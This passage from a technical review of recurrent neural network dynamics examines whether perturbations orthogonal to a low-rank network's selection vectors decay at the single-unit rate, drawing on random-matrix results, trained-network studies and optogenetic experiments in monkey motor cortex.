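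Random connections also enlarge the response to a **sustained input**. According to Ahmadian and colleagues' formula, a constant orthogonal input of size 1 eventually produces a displacement of size 1/√(1−g²), which is 1.15 at g = 0.5 and 1.67 at g = 0.8. The same factor applies to an input along u in the suppressive network of *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, where the structured part is −10uuᵀ and g = 0.5. Because the factor multiplies both responses, the response to a random input is still roughly eleven times the response to an aligned one.

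The remainder also makes τ harder to measure. An experimenter might estimate τ from how long spontaneous fluctuations stay correlated, but Erdős, Krüger and Renfrew show that in a random network driven by independent noise, the correlation decays with time constant τ/√(1−g²), which is 1.67τ at g = 0.8. If the experimenter used this value as the single-unit time constant, the early response to a pulse would look too fast and its tail too slow.

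### Reciprocal connections

The disc applies when the connection from unit i to unit j is unrelated to the one from j to i. In brain tissue, pairs of neurons connect in both directions more often than expected by chance. Erdős, Krüger and Renfrew (2019), in *Randomly coupled differential equations with elliptic correlations*, therefore let the two weights have a correlation ρ. The disc becomes an ellipse that extends to g(1+ρ) along the real axis, so the slowest mode has the time constant τ/(1−g(1+ρ)).

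For g = 0.5, the slowest time constant is 4τ at ρ = 0.5 and 1.33τ at ρ = −0.5, compared with 2τ without correlation. A typical perturbation is less affected. At ρ = 0.5, their formula gives 16% remaining after 3τ, compared with 11% for independent weights. Two remainders with equally large weights can therefore preserve perturbations for quite different lengths of time.

### Leakage into the latent dynamics

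Besides prolonging activity outside the latent dynamics, the random connections can give an orthogonal perturbation a component along the selection vector. A pulse of size 1 that passes once through an independent remainder becomes a random pattern of size g, whose component along ñ is typically g/√N. With 512 units and g = 0.5, that is about 2% of the pulse's original size.

The feedback can then prolong this component. Suppose m lies along ñ, with λ = 0.8 and τ = 100 ms. Repeated passes then add up to a slow tail of about 3.5% of the pulse times e^(−t/500 ms). This tail exceeds the activity outside the latent direction only after about 800 ms, when each is around 0.7% of the pulse. A random pulse, which also overlaps by chance from the start, would leave a tail of 5.7%, so making the pulse exactly orthogonal removes less than half of the slow tail in this network.

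Leakage matters much more if the structured connections are strong. Suppose the structured part is kuvᵀ, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors and k = √N. The random connections turn a fraction g/√N of an orthogonal pulse towards v, and the structured connections multiply it by √N and send it along u. If we count only one pass through the random part, the activity along u is typically g(t²/2τ²)e^(−t/τ). At g = 0.5, it peaks after 2τ at 14% of the pulse, which is also how much of the imposed pattern remains at that time. Adding units does not reduce this activity, because the two factors of √N cancel.

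A remainder that is **correlated with the low-rank part** can cause strong leakage even with ordinary connection strengths. *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure* measures this correlation by the overlaps

θₖ = nᵀ(gχ)ᵏm/N

The first overlap, θ₀, is the usual feedback strength at the zero state. Each later overlap, θₖ, measures how much activity along m overlaps with n after k passes through the remainder. These later overlaps vanish in large networks if the remainder is independent of m and n, with a variance that falls as 1/N, but they can stay large at any network size if the remainder is correlated with them.

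When only θ₀ and θ₁ are non-zero, the separate eigenvalues are

θ₀/2 ± √(θ₀²/4 + θ₁)

If θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 0.64, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and −0.8. A pulse along m is orthogonal to n, so without the remainder it would fade with time constant τ. With the remainder, the connections turn the pulse into a pattern that n selects, and feed it back along m. The component along m follows e^(−t/τ)cosh(0.8t/τ), which leaves 28% after 3τ and 18% after 5τ, instead of 5% and 0.7%. If θ₁ is instead −0.64, the eigenvalues are complex and the component along m changes sign as it fades.

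Correlation does not always add modes. If each overlap is a fixed fraction b of the one before it, the network still has only one separate eigenvalue, at θ₀ + b. With θ₀ = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the latent time constant is 5τ instead of the 2τ calculated from n and m alone.

A rank-one term can create only a handful of slow modes in this way. The size it needs grows exponentially with the number of separate eigenvalues, so with more than that it would outweigh the random part. Correlation still matters in practice, because training adjusts weights that usually start out random. The size of the remainder alone therefore can't predict the leakage in a trained network.

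Even a remainder drawn independently of m and n becomes correlated with ñ at a non-zero state, because the random connections help set each unit's current, which sets the gains contained in ñ. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that the separate eigenvalue at such states differed clearly from ñᵀm/N. When they shuffled the random weights but kept the gains, the difference disappeared. The same shuffling could be applied to a trained network to compare how an orthogonal pulse decays under the original remainder and under a shuffled one of equal strength.

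### Units with different time constants

If the connectivity is exactly low rank but each unit j has its own time constant τⱼ, the typical size of a random perturbation follows the root mean square of the units' exponential decays.

Differences in time constant between units can produce a slow tail without any feedback. If half the units have a time constant of 50 ms and the other half 150 ms, a random pulse decays with an effective time constant of 75 ms at first and 150 ms later. After 300 ms, 10% of the pulse is left, compared with 5% in a uniform network with the same average time constant of 100 ms.

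Unequal decay can also upset a cancellation between units, as in the three-unit network, and so create feedback. When the contributions of two groups of units cancel at first, the overlap that appears later is proportional to the difference between their two exponentials. For time constants of 90 and 110 ms, it peaks after about 100 ms at 7% of either group's original contribution. For 50 and 150 ms, it reaches 38%. Modest differences between units are therefore tolerable when the latent feedback is weak, but large ones can give the perturbation the overlap it was designed to avoid.

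To avoid this, the experimenter can make the pulse orthogonal to ñ *within* each group of units that share a time constant. The part of the pulse in each group then keeps its shape and fades at that group's rate. With K groups and rank R, this imposes KR conditions instead of R. If every unit has a different time constant, the only perturbations guaranteed to stay orthogonal are those confined to units whose entry is zero in every ñ.

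A random pulse in a large network needs no such design, as long as the time constants are unrelated to ñ.

### Simulation steps and networks without a leak

Computers simulate the rate equation in discrete steps. The simplest method, Euler's, replaces the state at each step by

x(t + Δt) = (1 − α)x(t) + α[Jφ(x(t)) + I], with α = Δt/τ

A small orthogonal perturbation keeps a fraction 1 − α of its size per step, whereas it would keep e^(−α) under the exact equation. With τ = 100 ms and steps of 20 ms, it keeps 80% instead of 82%, so its effective time constant is 90 ms instead of 100 ms. The table compares this with a latent mode at λ = 0.8, whose exact time constant is 500 ms.

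| Step | Orthogonal perturbation left after one step | Effective time constant, orthogonal | Effective time constant, latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 99% | 99.5 ms | 499 ms |
| 10 ms | 90% | 95 ms | 495 ms |
| 20 ms | 80% | 90 ms | 490 ms |
| 50 ms | 50% | 72 ms | 475 ms |
| 100 ms | 0% | None; gone after one step | 448 ms |

Coarse steps therefore shorten the orthogonal decay proportionally more than the latent decay, which exaggerates the contrast between them. A test on a trained network should compare the decay with 1 − α per step, because the network learned under that rule.

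Strong negative feedback is more sensitive to the step size. With λ = −10 and 20 ms steps, each step multiplies activity along m by 1 − 0.2 × 11 = −1.2, so the simulated activity would alternate in sign and grow, although the continuous network is stable.

The last row of the table, where α = 1, describes a network without a leak. Many recurrent networks in machine learning use such a rule, usually written h(t+1) = φ(Jh(t) + I). The next state depends on the present one only through Jh, so a change in h of any size that is orthogonal to every n disappears after one step. Any memory that lasts longer must be in the latent variables.

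With an independent random remainder, the orthogonal perturbation survives the first step. If the units are linear, its typical size after k steps is about gᵏ times its original size. At g = 0.8, about 33% remains after five steps and 11% after ten. Because the units have no leak, the remainder alone determines how long such a perturbation lasts.

### Gated units and state-space layers

Some networks learn how fast each unit forgets. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common building block in machine learning, the state changes according to

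hⱼ(t+1) = (1 − zⱼ)hⱼ(t) + zⱼcⱼ

The *update gate* zⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and cⱼ is a newly computed candidate value. The gate plays the role of α in the Euler step, but the network recomputes it at every step from the current input and state.

This changes both parts of the prediction. The GRU has three recurrent weight matrices, for the candidate, the update gate and a *reset gate*, which scales the state before it enters the candidate. To cause no feedback, a perturbation has to miss the selection vectors of all three matrices, with the candidate's vectors weighted by the reset gate. If each matrix has rank R, the perturbation has to meet up to 3R conditions.

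A perturbation that meets them shrinks in unit j by the factor 1 − zⱼ at each step. With the gate at 0.01, 61% is left after 50 steps. If an input then opens the gate to 0.9, 6% is left one step later. Because there is no fixed single-unit time constant, a test has to compare the decay with the gate values from the same run. The gates usually differ between units, so the perturbation also changes shape and can start to overlap with the input-selecting vectors, as it does when time constants are unequal.

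Long short-term memory (LSTM) units work similarly, with a *forget gate* that multiplies a stored value at every step. They have four recurrent matrices, so a perturbation of the stored value may have to meet up to 4R conditions. The stored value passes through a nonlinearity and an output gate before it reaches those matrices, so both weight the selection vectors in these conditions.

*Diagonal state-space layers* remove the feedback between units altogether. Each state variable follows

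hⱼ(t+1) = aⱼhⱼ(t) + input

with its own learned factor aⱼ. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to a time constant of about 100 steps, and 0.999 to about 1,000. Within such a layer there are no selection vectors to miss, so every perturbation of the state decays unit by unit, in any direction. Slow decay is then a property of the units that the perturbation reached, and says nothing about latent dynamics.

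In selective versions such as Mamba, the factors depend on the layer's current input. Perturbing the stored state leaves that layer's decay rates unchanged if its inputs stay the same, but perturbing the input can change how quickly the stored state decays. The earlier S4 layer starts from a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank one, so selection vectors matter again. To fade at the diagonal matrix's rates alone, a perturbation has to miss those vectors within each group of variables that share a decay rate.

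## How low-rank trained networks are, and what that does to the prediction

Training produces an exactly low-rank weight matrix only if the modeller constrains the rank. Otherwise the trained matrix usually has full rank, even when the activity varies in few directions and a much simpler matrix could perform the same task. A perturbation's decay depends on the network's actual weights, so a task that needs only a few directions does not guarantee fast decay in the others.

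### Networks trained at a fixed rank

Some modellers fix the rank before training and adjust only the connectivity vectors. Valente and colleagues did this for four tasks and kept the lowest rank that worked for each. Simple and context-dependent decisions needed rank one, while working memory and judging whether two stimuli match across a delay needed rank two. The derivation applies directly to these networks if the perturbation meets its other premises, so simulating a pulse orthogonal to the input-selecting vectors would check the simulation code rather than the prediction.

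These ranks are low partly because the tasks are simple. Valente and colleagues also trained unconstrained networks to report the K-th most recent value in a random series of +1s and −1s. This requires storing at least K values, and the rank needed to reproduce the networks' activity grew linearly with K.

### Low-rank learning on random initial weights

Researchers more commonly start from a random full-rank matrix and let training change every weight. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) split the trained matrix into the initial weights W₀ and the learned change ΔW. Their networks had 256 leaky tanh units. The tasks were to remember the sign of the last pulse in each of two channels, to average whichever of two noisy signals a context cue marked as relevant, and to compare two pulses separated by a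 delay.

To measure the rank of the learning, they left W₀ intact and kept only the largest singular terms of ΔW. Without initial weights (g = 0), the error fell to zero with two, four and six terms on the three tasks. With random initial weights, two to ten terms were enough to bring the error below 5% of its starting value, although gradient descent could have changed all 65,536 weights in any way.

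A pulse therefore has to satisfy at most about ten conditions to miss the part of the learned change that matters for the task, but W₀ still acts on it. If W₀ were independent of everything else and all gains were 1, the formula for random connections predicts that 31% of a typical pulse would remain after 3τ at g = 0.9, and 22% after 5τ. Without W₀, the figures would be 5% and 0.7%. The modeller's choice of initial weight strength would then largely determine how fast orthogonal perturbations fade, whatever the network had learned. This is an inference, since Schuessler and colleagues measured task error and not decay.

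The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Shuffling the entries of W₀ while keeping ΔW made performance much worse on all three tasks unless g was very small, so the learned change works only with the particular random weights the network started from.

A simpler case shows where the correlation comes from. Schuessler and colleagues trained a linear network to turn a constant input along a vector I into an output of a chosen size z, read out with weights w. To first order, the learned change is

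ΔW ∝ (Bᵀw)(BI)ᵀ, with B = (1 − W₀)⁻¹

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. The selection vector is BI, which is the steady state that the untrained network reaches when it receives the input. It contains I itself, what W₀ makes of I in one pass, what it makes of that in a second pass, and so on. In a large network, the cosine between BI and I is √(1 − g²), or 0.8 at g = 0.6. A pulse orthogonal to the task's input vector can therefore still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with the learned selection vector.

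The learned change can also be weak. For z = 0.5 and g = 0.6, the first-order result gives ΔW a size of 0.32. A pulse of size 1 exactly along the selection vector then produces a recurrent input of 0.32 through ΔW and 0.6 through the random weights W₀, so even in this direction the random weights provide more of the feedback.

### Operative dimensions in unconstrained networks

Schuessler and colleagues truncated only the learned change, but Krause, Cook and colleagues simplified the whole trained matrix in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022). They trained 20 networks of 100 units on context-dependent integration and another 20 to produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on a constant input. The units were leaky, with τ = 10 ms and a hyperbolic tangent activation function. Fewer than ten principal components explained over 95% of the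 variance in activity, but the singular values of the weight matrices decreased slowly.

The researchers first rebuilt the weight matrix from its largest singular terms. Two example networks, one for each task, needed 88 and 86 of their 100 terms to regain their original performance. The criterion was loose, allowing an error up to four times that of the full network. Adding terms did not always help. In one network, 60 terms reproduced the correct choices in two conditions, but adding the 61st sent the activity to the same choice in both. The extra term had slightly changed the dynamics near the start of the trial, when the two trajectories separate.

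Because the size of a singular term was a poor guide to its importance, they looked for *operative dimensions*, the directions whose removal most changes what the network does next. The method has three steps:

1. Choose about 120 points along the network's average trajectories during the task.
2. At each point, remove one direction from the weight matrix and measure how far the network's next state moves. Find the direction with the largest effect, then search for more among the directions orthogonal to it.
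3. Weight each direction by its effect and combine the results from all points into one ranked list, using singular value decomposition.

A direction a can be removed from either the column space or the row space of W. Removing it from the column space deletes the part of the recurrent input that lies along a, so column dimensions correspond to output vectors. Removing it from the row space replaces W with W − (Wa)aᵀ, which deletes the network's response to firing rates along a, so row dimensions correspond to selection vectors.

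For context-dependent integration, 15 column dimensions or 27 row dimensions were enough to restore the original performance. The sine wave required 29 column dimensions or 41 row dimensions. Krause and colleagues conclude that the networks are functionally low-rank and that the rest of the weight matrix plays essentially no role in the task.

That conclusion does not carry over to perturbations, because of how the method scores row dimensions. Removing a row dimension a changes the recurrent input by Wa(aᵀr), where r is the vector of firing rates. The size of this change is how strongly the connections transmit activity along a, multiplied by how much activity the network has along a during the task. A pulse adds its own activity along a, so of these two factors, only the strength of transmission matters for its feedback.

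Suppose the connections transmit activity along one direction with strength 0.2 and along another with strength 1.5. If ordinary activity has size 5 along the first and 0.01 along the second, removing the first changes the recurrent input by 1 and removing the second changes it by 0.015. The method would rank the first direction far higher, even though a small change in firing rates along the second would produce 7.5 times as much recurrent input as an equal change along the first.

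A pulse can therefore miss all 27 operative row dimensions and still receive strong feedback. In a *reduced* network, rebuilt from those 27 dimensions alone, activity in the other 73 would decay with the single-unit time constant (after gain weighting). The full network performs the task about equally well, but its remaining weights can feed back a pulse in any of those 73 dimensions.

How much they return is again inferred. The initial weights had a spectral radius of 1 (g = 1), and training barely changed the distribution of singular values. The table treats the full matrix as random and applies the continuous-time formula for a typical pulse. The last column assumes a root-mean-square gain of 0.7, because tanh units have lower gains when active.

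| Time after the pulse | Reduced network, pulse orthogonal to the 27 row dimensions | Full network, all gains 1 | Full network, gains about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 37% | 56% | 46% |
| 30 ms | 5% | 41% | 18% |
| 50 ms | 0.7% | 36% | 9% |

Krause and colleagues also compared the linearized dynamics of the full and reduced networks around points where activity changes slowly. A few operative dimensions were enough to reproduce the integration network's slowest mode, which barely decays, but reproducing the fast-decaying modes took the full weight matrix. The reduction therefore preserved the latent dynamics but changed the decay in other directions, which is the decay that the orthogonal prediction describes.

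The operative dimensions also depend on the points used to find them. A matrix built from dimensions found at random points performed much worse than one built from the same number found at points on the trajectories. Dimensions found in one context also performed poorly in the other. A strong perturbation or a change of context can move the network to a region where different dimensions matter.

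### Weak connections that correct errors

Krause and colleagues' networks could lose most of their weight dimensions with little loss of task performance. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (September 2026) reports a task in which even the weak terms mattered. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents to move along a track, stop in a reward zone and continue to the end. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so an agent had to estimate its position by adding up its speed over time, which is called *path integration*.

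The main agent had 512 units. The two largest singular values of its weight matrix were on average 5.2 times the mean of the rest, and activity along the two corresponding output vectors closely followed the agent's position. With only the first five terms of the matrix's singular value decomposition, the agent still collected over 75% of the rewards, but it needed at least 224 terms to collect over 99%. At speeds not used in training, it needed more than 128 terms to stop accurately without a cue. The activity had far fewer dimensions than the weight matrix, since 15 principal components were enough to collect over 99% of the rewards at the training speeds.

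To find out what the weak terms contributed, the researchers changed the agent's speed for a single time step. In the full network, the position estimate was wrong at first but returned to the expected value on the next step. When they cut the matrix to its first two terms just before that step, the estimate did not return. Keeping four terms reduced the error, but matching the full network took more than 224 terms. The result was similar in a two-dimensional navigation task, where errors were below 0.2 units of activity in the full network and above 1.0 after truncation to rank two.

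The corrections reach the position estimate through the leading selection vectors. If singular term k has output vector u⁽ᵏ⁾, selection vector v⁽ᵏ⁾ and singular value sₖ, then the input from term k to term 1 is

u⁽¹⁾ᵀWu⁽ᵏ⁾ = s₁v⁽¹⁾ᵀu⁽ᵏ⁾

A weak term generates activity along its own output vector, and the first selection vector picks up part of that activity on the next step. Each of these contributions was weak, and they were spread over many terms. Removing the inputs from later terms to either of the first two made rewards on uncued trials quickly fall to zero. Removing the inputs to later terms had almost no effect.

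A perturbation can affect the position estimate by the same route. A pulse orthogonal to v⁽¹⁾ and v⁽²⁾ has no direct effect on the estimate, but a later term can select the pulse and turn it into activity that v⁽¹⁾ then selects. The effect on position would appear one step late. An experimenter who treated the first two terms as the whole network would expect no effect.

These agents cannot be used to test decay with time constant τ, because their update rule has no leak. With only five terms, a pulse along 507 of the 512 dimensions would vanish after one step. The speed experiment also perturbed an input and measured the error in the position estimate instead of the total displacement. It shows that the weak terms affect the task, but it does not show how long they sustain a perturbation.

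### How many terms a task needs

The studies give very different answers to how many dimensions of connectivity are necessary, partly because they count them differently.

| Task and source | Largest singular terms needed | Smaller number found by another method |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration (Krause and colleagues) | 88 of 100 | 15 column or 27 row dimensions |
| Sine wave (Krause and colleagues) | 86 of 100 | 29 column or 41 row dimensions |
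| Context-dependent decision (Valente and colleagues) | 4 or 5, and many more with other training settings | Rank 1, fitted to the activity |
| Path integration (*High-rank connectivity scaffolds*) | 224 of 512 | None reported |

In every case where a second method was also used, keeping the largest singular terms gave a higher count than the task required. The count of 224 for path integration may therefore be too high as well, and a search for operative dimensions in those agents could settle this.

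The tasks also differ in how much precision they require. When a network chooses between two options, small errors don't change the choice if its activity still ends up on the correct side. In path integration, small errors add up and move the stopping point. The path-integration agents also learned from rewards, while the other networks learned from target outputs, so it is unclear how much of the need for high rank comes from the task itself.

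### Models fitted to activity

When the real weights are unknown, researchers often fit a model network to recorded activity and perturb the model instead. Valente and colleagues found the two populations in their context-dependent networks this way. The populations were apparent in a rank-one fit but not in the full-rank network's own weights, and silencing them in the full-rank network had the effects that the fit predicted.

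They also fitted rank-one networks to recordings from the frontal cortex of two monkeys performing a similar task. The models explained 66% and 57% of the variance in conditions left out of the fit. In the first monkey's model, 570 of 727 neurons had such small weights that silencing all 570 barely affected performance. If the real circuit had the same weights, activity added to those neurons should fade mostly with time constant τ. But the silencing result provides little evidence about how long added activity lasts, because it only measures how well the model performs the task without those neurons.

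Models with the same activity can respond very differently to a perturbation. *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics* (Jiayi Zhang, 2025) describes a test with artificial networks whose connections are all known. Zhang and a co-author trained a 200-unit network on a delayed decision, then trained several "twins" to copy the activity of each of its units. The twins reproduced both activity and behaviour almost perfectly, but their weights differed greatly from the original's. When they applied the same patterned perturbation to the original and a twin, the two networks diverged drastically.

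Fitting smaller circuit models to the responses showed that all the networks nevertheless shared the same latent low-rank connectivity. Perturbations aligned with this structure had highly consistent effects. This supports using low-rank models to choose stimuli that will affect the latent dynamics, but gives less support to their predictions about orthogonal stimuli. If the networks had only this shared connectivity and their units had the same leak, each small pulse should have produced the same response in every network. The responses diverged, which suggests that connections outside the shared structure fed some perturbations back. The work is a conference abstract and gives no effect sizes or decay times.

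Zhang's twins used data from every unit. In an experiment, most neurons go unrecorded, and a model fitted to the rest can have slow dynamics that the circuit does not. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, the mechanism proposed for the oculomotor integrator. The other was a *feedforward chain*, in which each pattern of activity drives the next and no pattern feeds back on itself.

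A model with five latent variables, fitted to 5% of the neurons in each circuit, matched the recorded activity very well. Both fits indicated a line attractor, with the longest time constant over 64 times the second longest. This was wrong for the chain, which has no line attractor because every eigenvalue of its weight matrix is zero.

A pulse that misses the slow direction fades quickly in the fitted model, but in the chain each stage passes it to the next, so it can remain in the circuit for about as many multiples of τ as there are stages left. The chain has nearly full rank, although its activity looks low-dimensional.

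A fit can also be wrong when the circuit is truly low-rank. Qian and colleagues simulated linear networks whose output vectors were orthogonal to their selection vectors, so λ was zero and no mode was slower than τ. With 5% of the units recorded, fits to a rank-two network contained one false slow direction, and fits to a rank-three network contained two.

The rank-one case shows why. Noise along n drives activity along m. With few units recorded, activity along n is hard to detect, while the larger activity along m remains visible. The two are correlated, because recent noise along n produced the activity along m. The fit therefore attributes the drive to feedback from m onto itself. For a large network with connection strength k and a recorded fraction f of the units, their formula for very long recordings gives a false feedback strength of

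λ = 2k²f(1−f)/(4 + 2k²f − k²f²)

This is zero when f = 1. The table converts it into the latent time constant that a fit would give. The true value is τ in every case.

| Connection strength k | 5% of units recorded | 50% of units recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1τ | 1.4τ |
| 10 | 3.2τ | 2.7τ |
| 50 | 24τ | 3.0τ |

The error is small for weak connections but can be very large for strong ones. With k = 50 and 5% of the circuit recorded, an experimenter would expect a pulse along m to last 24 times as long as an orthogonal one. In the real circuit, both would fade with time constant τ. Failing to find the slow response would be evidence against the fitted model, not against the prediction for orthogonal pulses.

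Qian and colleagues found similar errors in nonlinear networks with four different fitting methods. Some fits produced rhythms or stable states that the original network did not have, and adding hidden units to stand in for the unrecorded ones did not remove the problem. In circuits with symmetric connections, however, partial recording did not exaggerate the longest time constant, and the fits recovered line attractors correctly.

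A rank constraint may still improve predictions about perturbations. Qian and colleagues cite a study by O'Shea, Duncker and others that used light to stimulate neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. Models with unrestricted weights did not readily predict the responses, while low-rank models captured how quickly activity returned to its usual low-dimensional subspace. A plausible reason is that ordinary activity leaves many of an unrestricted model's weights undetermined, and these weights can feed a perturbation back into the network. A low-rank model rules out most such feedback, so its success is evidence for fast decay but does not confirm that the fitted input-selecting vectors are correct.

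### Measuring decay against overlap

None of these studies measured how decay time varies with a pulse's overlap with the selection vectors. This would be straightforward in an artificial network, because the modeller knows every weight and gain. At a steady state, a small pulse δx produces recurrent input WDδx, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains. The singular value decomposition of WD gives orthogonal pulse directions, and each direction's singular value is the amount of recurrent input that a pulse of size 1 in that direction produces.

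The modeller could deliver a small pulse along each direction and plot the fraction remaining after 3τ against that direction's singular value. In a network of exactly rank one, every direction but one has a singular value of zero, and 5% of a pulse along any of those directions should remain. A full-rank network should give a continuous range of fractions. For a large random matrix with g = 1 and all gains at 1, the formula for random connections predicts that about 6% remains at a singular value of 0.1, 41% at 1 and 77% at 1.9.

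Even a full-rank network therefore has some directions in which a pulse fades almost as fast as the leak allows, but they are rare. In a random 100-unit matrix of this strength, only about six of the 100 singular values are below 0.1. Schuessler and colleagues' networks would suit the test especially well because the modeller can set the strength of the initial weights, g, and compare the decay at g = 0 with the decay at g = 0.9 on the same task.

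## Perturbation experiments in animal brains

Experimenters do not know the connection weights or gains in an animal's brain, so they cannot aim a pulse to miss the selection vectors. They can still displace the activity, measure how it returns, and ask which kinds of circuit would behave that way. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues did this in the motor cortex of reaching monkeys in their December 2022 preprint, *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*.

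### Three hypotheses about motor cortex

During a reach, activity in motor cortex varies in only a few directions. O'Shea and colleagues compared three kinds of circuit that could produce this.

| Hypothesis | How the circuit works | Expected response to a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | The circuit can generate patterns in many dimensions, and a simple task uses only a few | Complex and long-lasting in most directions |
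| Low-dimensional subspace | Only activity within a small subspace shapes what happens next | Long-lasting if the perturbation reaches the subspace, otherwise brief |
| Path-following | Input from elsewhere moves the activity along a set path | Brief in every direction |

Low-rank networks belong to the subspace class. Recordings of undisturbed reaches fit all three hypotheses, which differ only in what they predict after activity leaves its usual course.

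### Light pulses during a reach

The first experiments used *optogenetics*, in which a virus makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. The researchers targeted excitatory neurons in the primary motor cortex and neighbouring premotor cortex of two macaques. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a go cue and then reached. On randomly chosen trials, the researchers delivered a 200 ms pulse of light at one of several times, from before the target appeared to the start of the movement. They kept the light in the same place over many sessions and moved the electrodes around it, which let them record from 205 to 246 neurons at each of four sites.

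Firing rates changed strongly up to about 2 mm from the light. The displacement was longer than the *task diameter*, the largest distance between any two states the network visited on unstimulated trials. Much of it lay in the *task-activity space*, the 16 to 18 principal components that captured most of the task-related variance. The share of its length in that space was greater than the roughly 26% to 30% expected for a random displacement.

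The displacement nevertheless decayed rapidly when the light turned off, and the monkeys' reaches did not change. The only behavioural effect was a modest delay in starting to move when the light hit premotor cortex at the go cue.

The light also had nearly the same effect whatever the monkey was doing. O'Shea and colleagues modelled the firing rates as task-related activity plus a stimulation term common to all reach directions and stimulation times. Letting the task-related part differ between stimulated and unstimulated trials did not improve the fit. The light shifted all the trajectories in parallel without changing the distances between them.

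This is a little surprising for such a large perturbation. A 200 ms pulse is more like a sustained input than an instantaneous kick, and a large sustained input should lower the gains and shrink the latent activity even if it is orthogonal to every selection vector. The neurons presumably stayed in a range where their responses were nearly linear. O’Shea and colleagues consider purely additive effects a special case and expect that stronger light could drive neurons towards their maximum firing rates, which would bring different states closer together.

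The fast decay is evidence against the reservoir hypothesis. When the researchers perturbed random excitatory cells in a representative reservoir network, the responses lasted much longer than those in the monkeys. One example network can't rule out every possible reservoir, but a reservoir would need some special property for such a large displacement to decay so quickly.

A simpler subspace model failed as well. The researchers fitted a latent linear dynamical system to the unstimulated trials, and it reproduced the slow task-related activity. Because the displacement overlapped with the task-activity space, the model also wrongly predicted that the displacement would decay slowly. Adding the stimulated trials to the fit corrected the prediction, but only for the stimulation pattern in the data. When the researchers shuffled that pattern across neurons, to imitate chance differences in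 how much light-sensitive protein each one carries, the model again predicted slow decay.

### Task-activity space and task-dynamics space

The linear model was wrong because it inferred feedback from high variance in a direction. O'Shea and colleagues therefore distinguish the task-activity space from the *task-dynamics space*, which contains the directions along which activity determines how task-related activity evolves.

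Two variables are enough to reproduce the error. Let z be a slow variable that drives a second, larger pattern of activity c:

z(t+1) = 0.98z(t)

c(t+1) = 5z(t)

In undisturbed activity, c is always about 5.1 times z. c accounts for 96% of the variance and appears to lose only 2% of its size per step. But c influences nothing, so a displacement of c alone disappears after one step. A model with one latent variable, fitted to undisturbed activity, would combine z and c into a single slow pattern and predict that about 80% of the displacement remains after ten steps.

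The connectivity here has rank one, with output vector (0.98, 5) and selection vector (1, 0). The displacement lies almost along the output vector and is exactly orthogonal to the selection vector.

### A network of excitatory and inhibitory units

O'Shea and colleagues propose that c corresponds, in the monkeys' cortex, to a *co-activation pattern* in which excitatory and inhibitory neurons both fire above their usual rates. To test this, they built linear networks of 1,500 to 2,500 units. Each unit either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them (Dale's law), and total excitation balanced total inhibition. They picked a random subspace with one dimension per hundred units (15 to 25 dimensions) as the task-dynamics space.

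They required this space to be *self-contained*, meaning that activity inside it depends on its own past and on outside input, but not on activity elsewhere in the network. If the columns of C are a basis for the space and W is the weight matrix, the condition is

CᵀWν = ACᵀν for every pattern of activity ν

where A is a small matrix that describes the dynamics within the space. A displacement δ orthogonal to the space has Cᵀδ = 0. It follows that CᵀWδ = 0, so the displacement is still orthogonal one step later, and at every step after that.

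A low-rank network satisfies the condition automatically, and its selection vectors span the task-dynamics space. Self-containment is weaker than low rank because Wδ does not have to be zero. The rest of the connections, which stayed largely as random as they were before fitting, can amplify or prolong an orthogonal displacement, provided that none of the resulting activity enters the task-dynamics space.

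In the fitted networks, the response to simulated light developed in three steps:

1. The light excites only excitatory units. The connections turn this imbalance into a much larger activation of both kinds of unit. In a network that obeys Dale’s law, the largest amplification factor grows with the square root of the number of units.
2. Once both kinds are equally active, their outputs nearly cancel, and the co-activation collapses.
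3. What remains is essentially random. Only about a tenth of the length of a random pattern falls in the task-dynamics space, and the rest decays without affecting the task.

The first two steps are the balanced amplification that Murphy and Miller proposed.

The displacement overlapped with the task-activity space because of the same amplification. Task-related activity also creates small imbalances between excitation and inhibition, which the connections amplify into co-activation. Co-activation therefore appears among the leading principal components of ordinary activity, although its overlap with the task-dynamics space was no greater than chance.

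The researchers fitted the network weights to unstimulated trials only. Simulated light produced a displacement that overlapped with the task-activity space more than expected by chance and decayed quickly, as in the monkeys. But the researchers used stimulated trials to fit the linear mapping from model units to recorded neurons, holding out some combinations of reach direction and stimulation time for testing. The agreement with individual neurons is therefore weaker evidence than the quick decay.

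Just before a reach, activity in motor cortex changes greatly, and in much the same way whatever the direction of the reach. Based on this account, O'Shea and colleagues suggest that the change is partly a by-product, the amplified response to the input that actually starts the movement. Many researchers have taken the change for the trigger of the movement, but light pulses evoked a similar pattern without making the monkeys move.

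These results support the subspace hypothesis, because a very large displacement left no trace in the task-related activity, but they do not measure a single-unit time constant. The model's update rule, ν(t+1) = Wν(t) + input, has no separate leak, so anything that lasts longer than one step persists through the connections. The co-activation pattern collapses quickly because strong feedback cancels out, not because feedback is absent.

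It would also be hard to estimate τ from the recordings. If the task-related activity had a time constant of 500 ms, 82% of a displacement along it would remain after 100 ms. With time constants of 50, 20 and 10 ms, 14%, 0.7% and less than 0.01% would remain. Researchers can therefore rule out the 500 ms value with confidence and still be unable to distinguish among the shorter ones, especially after smoothing spikes into firing rates.

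### Electrical stimulation and the path-following hypothesis

A path-following circuit would also have recovered quickly from the light. To distinguish it from a subspace circuit, an experimenter has to displace activity *inside* the task-dynamics space, where only the subspace hypothesis allows a long-lasting response. O'Shea and colleagues reasoned that a stimulus that can change behaviour probably reaches that space, so they then used electrical stimulation.

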